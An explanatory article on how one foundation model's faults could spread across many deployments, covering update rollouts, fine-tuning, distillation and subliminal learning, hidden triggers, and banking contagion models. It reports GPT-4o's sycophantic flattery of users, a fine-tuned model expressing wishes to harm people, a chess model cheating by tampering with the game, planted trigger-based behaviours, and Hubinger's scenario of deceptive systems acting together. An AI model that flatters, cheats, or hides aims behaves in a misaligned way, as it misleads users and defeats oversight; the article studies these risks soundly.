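# How one foundation model's misbehaviour could spread across thousands of deployments

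## What does it mean for one AI model's failure to spread?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and many organisations then use in their own products, either directly or after further training. An airline's chat assistant, a program that drafts doctors' notes and a tool that checks code may come from different companies but run on the same model. A flaw in that model's behaviour could then appear in all of them at once, along with thousands of other products. Researchers in AI and economics have begun to study how such a failure would spread and how large it could get. Nobody has yet seen one at full scale, so they rely on mathematical models, experiments and a handful of smaller incidents.

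The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University, where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and other things are built on it, and they added that "poorly-constructed foundations are a recipe for disaster". They worried about homogenization, in which a whole field comes to build on a few models and each flaw in one of them passes into everything that developers adapt from it. The expense of training encourages this, because a model has to be used many times to recoup it, as Bommasani, Creel and colleagues pointed out in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). By then GPT-3, an early model from the company OpenAI, powered hundreds of applications.

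A deployer is an organisation that uses a foundation model in its own product or operations. Examples include a bank that screens loan applications with a model and a two-person start-up that sells a chatbot with a new interface. A developer can also be a deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Deployers do not always know which models they depend on. A company that buys from two software suppliers to reduce its risk may find that both use the same model, according to a joint study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, summarised in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

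### Misbehaviour and outages

An alignment failure is a model pursuing or doing something that its developer and users did not intend, whereas in an outage the model is unavailable. This difference greatly affects how soon anyone notices the problem. When a service goes down, people complain straight away, and Ookla, a network-testing firm, can track AI disruptions from those complaints alone. It counted the days when a service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. *AI risk surface has shifted* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that Ookla found 51 such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six in the same quarter of 2025.

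A misbehaving model can be hard to notice because it still answers fluently and on time, and most of its answers may be fine. One episode at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives some idea of how long bad output can go undiagnosed, although the fault was in the systems used to run the model, not in the model itself. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then there were two more bugs, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained from early August, but until late in the month their complaints looked like ordinary feedback. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Repairs continued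 into mid-September.

Much the same happened the following spring with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. InfoQ (2026), in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, reported that three unrelated product changes had each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so their symptoms did not match. Users noticed that something was wrong, and Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, but they could not tell whether they all had the same problem.

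A flaw in a model's judgement could take longer still to find. In *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), Alex Leytes of the software firm NICE Actimize considers an attack on an AI supplier that serves many banks. Leytes argues that corrupted models could worsen lending decisions or fraud checks for weeks before the losses grew large enough for a supervisor to measure. The argument isn't based on an actual case, but it is plausible, because a bad loan looks like any other until the borrower stops paying.

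### Common shock, direct contagion and amplification

People who call a failure "contagious" may have any of three processes in mind.

A common shock is one event that hits many deployers at the same time because they rely on the same thing, without anything passing between them. The most familiar AI example is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked harmless. One rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, and together the changes probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it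 even though a few expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

The sycophantic ChatGPT update was an alignment failure in the strict sense, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy and the service never went down. It also shows that people can discover misbehaviour within days when it is conspicuous enough. But ChatGPT is a single product, so although the update reached a great many users at once, it is an inference that a similar failure could reach a great many companies.

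Direct contagion is failure that passes from one deployer, agent or bank to another through a link between them. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending a payment or editing a record, as well as answering questions.) In online news, for example, one site publishes an article that its AI system has rewritten from somewhere else, a second site's system rewrites that version, and each copy can pick up the mistakes of the last. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested this with 100 BuzzFeed articles. They used GPT‑4 to write ten factual questions about each article, then had GPT‑3.5, an older model, rewrite the article repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the questions could still be answered. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

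Some of that fall is probably due to omission, since a jokey version for teenagers can easily drop the detail needed to answer a question. Both models are also long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The example is still useful because it shows how a mistake reaches the next site through the text, which would happen even if every site used a different model.

Amplification occurs when deployers react to a failure, or to one another, in ways that make the harm worse. Hammond and colleagues recall a harmless instance from 2011, in which two very simple pricing bots on Amazon kept responding to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with present-day AI in medical billing. Clinics use AI to write up treatment in whatever way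 earns the highest payment, and insurers use AI to find grounds for paying less. If the clinics' systems begin to exploit the same ambiguity in the billing rules, the insurers' systems learn from the resulting claims to refuse more of them, and each side's behaviour then shapes what the other learns next. Billing, refusals and paperwork all grow, even though each system may score well when tested alone.

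Simulations have produced spirals of this general kind. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed AI agents in simulated bank runs and similar situations, where each agent's decision changed the conditions the others faced. Collective failures appeared across model families, so they were not limited to one developer's models.

A large real failure would probably mix all of these processes. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may not affect another. For example, breaking the chain of rewrites would stop an error from travelling down it, but would not have helped ChatGPT's users in April 2025, because their problem did not spread through such a chain.

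Common shocks are most likely in a monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same model or different models that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop if every field grows the same variety. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers distinguish concentration risk, which comes from sharing a supplier, from correlation risk, in which separate systems make similar bad decisions because they learned from similar data or follow similar logic. Two insurers could buy different models from different companies and underprice the same hazard, even with no system outage. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it reports what informed people worry about but not how often it happens, as Business Quarter notes. Experiments do show that models from different developers share many of their errors.

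### A thousand deployers

A small calculation shows why sharing matters even when it makes no individual deployer any less safe. Suppose that 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of serious misbehaviour in a given year. (Both figures are invented.)

If the failures are independent, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. In roughly 96 years out of 100, between 4 and 16 deployers would fail. The chance of fifty failures in one year, almost 13 standard deviations above the average, is less than one in a billion billion.

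Now suppose all 1,000 run on one model with a hidden fault that has a 1% chance each year of causing failures everywhere. Each deployer still faces a 1% risk, and the expected number of failures is still 10 a year. But now all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other years.

The table also includes a case between these two, in which each deployer has a 0.5% chance of failing independently and the shared fault has a 0.5% chance of affecting all of them.

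| | Expected failures a year | Typical year | Chance of 50 or more | Average over the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10 | about 10 | below 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 19 |
| Half the risk shared | about 10 | about 5 | 1 in 200 | just over 500 |
| All the risk shared | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The last column shows what risk managers call expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. It rises about fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the expected number stays the same.

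Anyone who judged these arrangements by their track records would rank them the wrong way round. With fully shared risk, the chance of ten years without a single failure is about 90%. With independent risks, the chance of even one year without a failure is about 1 in 23,000. A long period without failures among deployers of the same model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

The part of each deployer's risk that is independent of the others' is its idiosyncratic risk, and it averages out as deployers multiply. Ross and colleagues give the general rule. They state it for the actions of any population of agents in a shared system, and the same algebra holds for failures. Let N deployers each have outcomes with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average outcome is then

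$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not contain N, so adding deployers never reduces it. In the middle row of the table, ρ is about one half, so about half of the variance in the bottom row remains however many deployers there are.

The bottom row of the table is an extreme case. Deployers use the same model for different jobs and adapt it in different ways, so a single fault would probably not appear in every product, or do equal harm where it did. But the table counts only failures, and leaves out how much harder they are to cope with when they happen all at once. The Decoder mentions, among the insurance industry's concerns, a case in which a court ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented. An airline can pay for that, and so can an insurer. Kevin Kalinich, head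 of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a fault further up the supply chain that causes a thousand losses together, as Tom's Hardware reported.

### Why researchers turned to bank failures

Economists already had mathematical models of this problem in banking, where a bank that looks sound when a supervisor examines it alone can still fail along with others, either because it has lent to them or because it holds the same assets. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) start from the premise that a financial system can survive the loss of one member because trouble is mostly separate from bank to bank, so the rest can absorb it. They argue that this premise fails once many agents run on one foundation model. Both are economists in the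 US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. They prove their results as theorems and use illustrative numbers throughout.

Earlier writers on foundation models had warned of shared flaws, but work that applies the banking models to them directly dates from 2026 and is mostly theoretical. Ross and colleagues tested their argument in a simulated market with a single asset. Leytes built an artificial network of 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, in which a compromised supplier impairs many banks at once (a common shock), losses then spread through loans between banks (direct contagion), and forced asset sales deepen the damage (amplification). Financial supervisors have tools for risks that build up across a whole system, but these may not fully carry over to AI. They address human failure, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, and AI agents at rival firms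 may settle on the same behaviour without anyone having agreed to it.

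## How does a fault in a base model reach the products built on it?

Most deployers don't have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text over the internet to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose computers run the model and return an answer, so a change on the developer's side changes the product too. Other deployers download a model and train it further, and developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. A fault can spread by any of these routes, in anywhere from minutes to years. It can also be present in every copy from the start but have no effect until an outside event triggers it.

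### Updates to a hosted model

A hosted model can change for all its users within a day or two. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing the model itself. Restoring the older version took about 24 hours because engineers worked carefully to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

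It is harder to establish whether the update reached other companies' products, because both of OpenAI's accounts discuss only ChatGPT. Other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through an interface called an API, and one of the models it could request was "chatgpt-4o-latest". That name points to the newest ChatGPT model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Products that used it probably received the flattering version, while those that used a dated version of GPT‑4o probably did not. Pan writes in *The AI Rollback Ritual* that business applications which had run stably for months began endorsing terrible ideas, but identifies no such application and gives no evidence. The update very likely reached some API customers, but nobody has published a count.

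Engineers call a name like "chatgpt-4o-latest" a floating alias, because the model behind it changes. A deployer can instead pin its product to a dated version, which stays the same until the deployer switches. With pinning, a bad update no longer reaches every product on the same day, and a cautious company can test the new version first or wait to see whether others report problems. But a pinned product doesn't get improvements automatically either, and its model keeps whatever faults it already had.

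Another limit of pinning is that it keeps only the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, unchanged. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recalled Anthropic saying that it does not change a model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025 a botched upgrade to the software that runs the models made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, even for customers who had pinned that version.

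This was one of three overlapping bugs that Anthropic spent the late summer of 2025 tracking down. How badly they affected a deployer depended largely on where it bought access, because Anthropic sells Claude both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic, the misrouting bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The bug that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters did not affect those two services. The harm was also uneven among direct customers, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

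Most of the damage also came outside the worst hour, because a low rate of misrouting that goes undiagnosed for weeks can do more harm than a high rate that lasts an afternoon. A hypothetical company that sent 100,000 requests a day and got the average share of misrouting would have had 800 misrouted each day at 0.8%, the rate when the bug began on 5 August. By 29 August, when a routine change made the bug worse, the total would have been about 19,000. The worst hour, at 16%, would have added fewer than 700.

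Some faults spread through parts of the system unrelated to the model. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI changed the configuration of an internal service that handles sign-in and other basic functions, and the new settings did not work with the version of the service already running. Errors appeared in ChatGPT, the API and the programming tool Codex together. Engineers reversed the change after 51 minutes. But OpenAI (2026) reported that a separate bug kept them from properly blocking the bad settings, and about an hour and a half later an automated system installed them again, causing another 34 minutes of errors. This was an outage, not misbehaviour, but a single change affected a consumer product and outside companies' software at the same time.

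Ordinary software has already produced a similar failure on a much larger scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running its Falcon program, and Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Many customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind, much as developers pin a product to a fixed version of a model, but the setting did not cover data files, so their computers crashed too.

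| Incident | What changed | Known reach | Time to undo it | Would pinning have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A data file for security software | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair the machines | No |
| GPT‑4o, April 2025 | The model | ChatGPT's users, and an unknown number of API customers | About five days from first release | Yes, for API customers |
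| Claude, August–September 2025 | Software and servers that run the models | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour | About six weeks | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Settings of an internal service | Some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex | 85 minutes, in two spells | No |

A hosted model is easier to repair than the 8.5 million computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, because the developer can restore the old version on its own servers. But that does not undo what the model did in the meantime. If a product has sent emails, approved claims or changed a company's code, somebody has to find the bad actions among the good ones, whereas it was obvious which computers had crashed.

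### Models that companies download and train further

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. Deployers often fine-tune their copy, which means training it a little more on examples from their own field. A fault in the original spreads only as fast as people download the model, but faulty copies are hard to recall. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but can't alter copies on other people's computers and may not know how many exist.

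How many products share the fault then depends on whether it survives fine-tuning. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that models often inherit security weaknesses from their base model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) examined a deliberately planted bias and found that further training on an unrelated subject weakened it but did not remove it, even when that training was long. A weakened fault is not necessarily safer, because if it appears in a quarter as many answers, it can still be present in every product, and each deployer is less likely to notice it.

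Whether a deployer inherits a fault may also depend on the stage at which it copies the model. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then tune it to follow instructions and behave well. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared how often models before and after this tuning changed their answers because of a hint in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user. Four of the five untuned models did so only 0.2–4% as often as their tuned counterparts. Where the intermediate stages could be tested, the rate on questions that the model knew how to answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first round of tuning. A company that starts from the untuned model may therefore avoid this fault, but it could easily introduce it by tuning the model in the usual way, because the bias appeared after tuning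 in several model families.

Fine-tuning can also create new faults. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT‑4o on code with security holes and it then expressed a wish to harm people when asked questions unrelated to code. The paper tested many more models and found the effect consistently only in those with more than 200 billion weights. Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, showed that models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so a company that stopped training in time could keep the skill and avoid much of the harm.

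Training data more ordinary than bad code can also cause misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used pairs of training sets that were identical except for one reversed fact. Models trained on the false version became more broadly misaligned, and the effect was larger the more strongly the model still "believed" the true version after training. Even data that contains nothing false can cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its original context, but models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it.

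These faults start with individual deployers, but they may not average out across deployments as idiosyncratic risks do. If fine-tuning can easily make a base model misbehave, many companies that fine-tune it on similar customer-service records might introduce the same fault. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### Models that learn from an older model's answers

Training on another model's output, called distillation, is a standard way to make a small model behave like a large one, but it can also pass a habit from one generation to the next. From GPT‑5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT‑5.1's launch. The habit came from training for a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally rewarded such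 metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains. The habit still appeared in early tests of GPT‑5.5.

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this process, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted anything that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" far more often than before. Traits passed between copies of GPT‑4.1 in this way, but not from GPT‑4.1 to Alibaba's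 model Qwen.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights and something then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any given input, let J be the matrix that says how much the model's output changes when its weights change slightly. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. Comparing that movement with the teacher's gives

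$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it. This holds whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so it could move away from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, though the algebra covers only one training step and real training takes many.

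Later experiments have made the distinction between same and different models less clear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of very small models with public training histories, which let them vary one factor at a time. They counted how often a student came to favour its teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured how large the rise was in those cases. The comparison students had teachers with no such preference.

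| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but far more weakly. Most of these models have about 160 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, so the percentages may not hold for commercial systems.

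It is also unclear how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect vanished when they trained all of the weights instead, and it also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when its system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% when it had no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw traits pass only under low-rank training. They argue that the student learns a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that this rarely works across models because each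 represents concepts differently. However, Tang and colleagues did get a trait to pass when training every weight of a small model, so the effect is not purely a product of LoRA.

Replication has gone reasonably well. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the animal result and also tested politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect with any trait, and nobody knows why.

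*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complicated misbehaviour can pass between models in the same way as a harmless taste for owls. The teacher model cheated at chess by tampering with the game when it faced an opponent it could not beat honestly. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a short piece of text). This is realistic inside a company that owns both models, but outsiders usually see only the finished text. The paper also found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron.

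A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits without reading anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an older model only graded the student's answers, yet the student picked up its preference in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups. The experimenters detected no transfer when the grader was built on a different model. Traits may also change as they pass between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that in about 75% of tests some other trait increased more than the teacher's own, often a similar one, such as a preference for a related animal. A developer that checks a new model only for the old model's exact fault could therefore miss a different one. The effects can also extend to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an image generator drew more cats when it used a cat-loving student to interpret its prompts.

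A fault on this path spreads through new model releases, so it takes months, while a server update takes hours. It reaches whoever adopts the new model, including companies that avoided the old one. Filtering the training text for signs of the fault may not stop it, since in these experiments it spread even after filters removed every visible trace. Starting from a different base model helps much more, though it would not have stopped a visible habit like the goblins, which any model can copy.

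### Faults that need a trigger

A model may have a fault that appears only in situations its testers never tried, and every copy of the model would share it. Many twentieth-century programs, for example, stored the year as two digits, and those that nobody had fixed were due to go wrong together on 1 January 2000. For an AI model, the trigger could be a date, a market crash, a new law or a phrase in a widely read document. There is no recorded case of such an event making many companies' AI products misbehave, but there is evidence that the conditions for it exist.

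Models can learn rules of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. Its students, trained only on numbers the teacher produced, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the others. An engineer who tested a student only on prompts without such names would have found nothing wrong. The students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, much lower than the teacher's 95.5%.

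The software that runs a model can also hide a fault for a long time. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token on one type of chip, so they added a workaround. Without their knowing, it also hid a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chip. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the original problem, and the deeper bug began to corrupt answers. It appeared only in certain configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The bug had stayed hidden for eight months, though it was triggered by Anthropic's own update rather than by an outside event affecting many companies.

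A shared trigger is dangerous because it removes the early warnings. Suppose 1,000 companies each handle 10,000 requests a day, and a fault strikes one request in a million at random. There would be about ten failures a day, and one of the companies would probably report the problem before long. If the fault instead depends on an event that occurs once in five years, there might be no failures for 1,800 days, then failures at all 1,000 companies on the same morning. Testing on requests from before the event would not reveal the fault, however many were used, because none of them would contain the trigger.

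A fault that needs a trigger spreads as fast as the trigger does, because the faulty copies are already in use. Pinning a product to one version of the model does not protect it and may prolong the trouble. The developer can withdraw a hosted version once it knows about the fault, but companies that run downloaded copies must each act for themselves. Before the trigger appears, the only real defence is for somebody to guess it or to find the fault by examining the model's inner workings.

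### Would models from one family be aligned or misaligned together?

In the 2020 essay *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be much alike during a "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes vastly more capable than it is now. Training an advanced model costs far more than running one, so Hubinger expected most organisations to use copies of the first such model, with some fine-tuning, instead of building their own. A government that insisted on building its own would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Once developers used one AI system to help build the next, the new system would probably resemble the old one in its alignment. Hubinger therefore thought that aligned and misaligned systems were unlikely to exist side by side.

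One reader replied that similar algorithms don't imply similar alignment. Companies fine-tune models on different data for different jobs, and this reader expected alignment to depend heavily on that. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a model is general enough to do all the jobs, he argued, further training mostly determines which one it does. A bit of extra training on insurance claims won't change whether the model is really trying to do what people ask or pursuing some other aim.

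The fine-tuning experiments support the reader's view more than Hubinger's. GPT‑4o became hostile after training on insecure code, while ordinary GPT‑4o did not, so models built on the same base can differ greatly in alignment. But those experiments show fine-tuning breaking good behaviour, not removing a bad aim that was there from the start. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which studied a planted bias, suggests that removal is harder. Assuming that a sound base will keep the models built on it sound is therefore riskier than assuming that a bad fault in the base will appear in many of them. Even the second assumption is uncertain, because the faults that researchers have followed through further training were mostly simple ones they had planted.

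Hubinger's point about AI systems helping to build their successors seems strongest when the successor starts from the same base model. Subliminal learning can then pass on even traits that aren't visible in the training data. The effect is weak between unrelated models, which suggests that a rival with its own base is more independent. Copying another model's training methods may spread faults more than copying its data, since several model families became sycophantic through similar tuning and needn't have inherited the trait from one another.

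The two also disagreed about whether the world would get a warning before a serious failure. Hubinger feared that deceptive systems with the same aims could all wait for the best moment and then act together. The reader expected earlier signs, because a clumsy system might get caught, one that faced replacement might take a risk, or a researcher might expose the deception. Hubinger replied that a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will share its aims. They also differed on what counts as a warning. The reader included deception that a developer finds during training, whereas Hubinger compared that to studying a reactor meltdown in a laboratory, which is different from having Chernobyl as an example. The sycophantic version of GPT‑4o served as a public warning within days, but it flattered people openly and had no plan to hide.

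## How do banks fail together?

Economists have two families of mathematical models for banks that fail together. Models of direct contagion trace losses through the loans banks have made to one another. Models of common exposure leave out those loans and estimate how much damage one bad year would do to all the banks that hold the same assets.

Both depend on capital, which is what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of 110 and debts of 90 has capital of 20. The first 20 of losses fall only on its owners. If it loses more than that, it is insolvent, and the people and banks that lent to it start to lose money.

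### Following a loss from bank to bank

When debts run in a straight line, each bank's loss is easy to work out. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100 but has only 40 left. B owes bank C 90 and has 10 in other assets. A pays its 40, which gives B 40 + 10 = 50, so C gets 50 of the 90 it expected. A left 60 unpaid, but C loses only 40, because B's capital absorbed the other 20. If C has capital of more than 40, it survives and the failures stop there.

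Real debts often run in circles, which makes the sum harder. What A can pay may depend on what B pays A, which depends in turn on what A pays B. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by working out every bank's payments at once. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, counting whatever it receives from the others. If it cannot pay in full, its lenders share what there is in proportion to their claims. In symbols, bank i pays

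$$p_i = \min\Big(\bar p_i,\; c_i + \sum_j a_{ji}\,p_j\Big)$$

Here p̄ᵢ is the total bank i owes, cᵢ is what it owns apart from its claims on other banks, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies this rule for all the banks at once, and that under mild conditions only one does.

One way to find what each bank can pay is to assume that they all pay in full, see which ones can't, and keep correcting. Suppose bank X owes bank Y 100, while Y owes X 50 and its depositors another 50. Both start with capital of 10. X then loses 30 on bad loans, which leaves it with assets of 30 besides what Y owes it. Y has 10 besides what X owes it. If Y paid in full, X would have 80 and would pay all of it to Y. But Y would then have only 90, split equally between X and the depositors because it owes them the same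 amount, so X could pay only 75. That would leave Y with 85. The corrections keep shrinking, and the payments settle at 70 from X and 80 from Y.

X's shortfall grew from 20 to 30 as the loss went round the circle, but the real loss is still the 30 that X lost on its loans. X's owners, Y's owners and Y's depositors each bear 10 of it. The clearing rule only moves losses around. Actual bankruptcies add to them through legal fees, delays and assets sold for less than they are worth, and later economists included those costs. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) still treats the basic rule as the standard way to think about debts between banks.

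### Is it safer to have many links?

When a bank fails owing money to twenty other banks instead of one, each lender loses less, but more lenders lose something. In 2000, the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale used a model of four banks to argue that extra links make the system safer because more lenders share the loss. Others thought extra links would give trouble more ways to spread. Which view is right depends on the size of the loss.

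Suppose four banks each owe the others 100 in total and have lent them the same amount. Each has 12 to spare after paying its depositors, who must be paid before other banks. Bank A then loses so much that it would fall 30 short on its debts to the other banks, or 60 in a worse case, even if they repaid it in full. In a ring, A owes everything to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. In the fully linked network, each bank owes a third of its debt to each of the others. In the third arrangement, A and B lend only to each other, as do C and D.

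| A's shortfall | Ring | Fully linked | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 other banks fail, depositors lose nothing | No other bank fails, depositors lose nothing | 1 other bank fails, depositors lose 18 |
| 60 | 3 other banks fail, depositors lose 24 | 3 other banks fail, depositors lose 24 | 1 other bank fails, depositors lose 48 |

With a shortfall of 30, the fully linked banks lose 10 each and can all absorb it. In the ring, B takes the whole 30, fails and passes 18 on to C, which fails and passes 6 on to D. With a shortfall of 60, the fully linked banks lose 20 each, more than any of them can absorb, so they all fail. The separate pairs now have the fewest failures, because C and D have no links to A, but the loss that C and D escaped falls on depositors instead.

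Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the same switch happens with any number of similar banks, provided they owe one another enough. Let n be the number of banks, a what each normally earns and v what it must pay its depositors and other outside creditors. If one bank suffers a loss, everything turns on whether that loss is larger than

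$$\epsilon^{*} = n\,(a - v)$$

which is all the spare money in the system. Below that threshold the fully linked network has the fewest failures and the ring has the most. Above it, every bank fails in both, and a network of blocks with only weak links between them does better. In the four-bank example the threshold is 48. A's original losses were 42 and 72, since its own spare 12 went first, so they fall on either side of it.

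The threshold also depends on how many banks suffer the loss at once. With p banks, the threshold falls to n(a − v)/p, so a loss that the system would easily absorb at one bank can bring down every bank when five suffer it together. The switch is less sudden if banks can raise cash by selling part of their investments. In a middle range of losses, the fully linked network is then still safer than the ring but less safe than some networks of separate blocks.

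Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which banks a large loss would reach. They gave each bank a distance from the failed one, equal to 1 plus the average distance of the banks that owe it money, weighted by the size of each debt. Every bank closer than a critical distance fails. The most dangerous bank is therefore the one closest to all the others. Standard measures of network importance may pick out a different bank.

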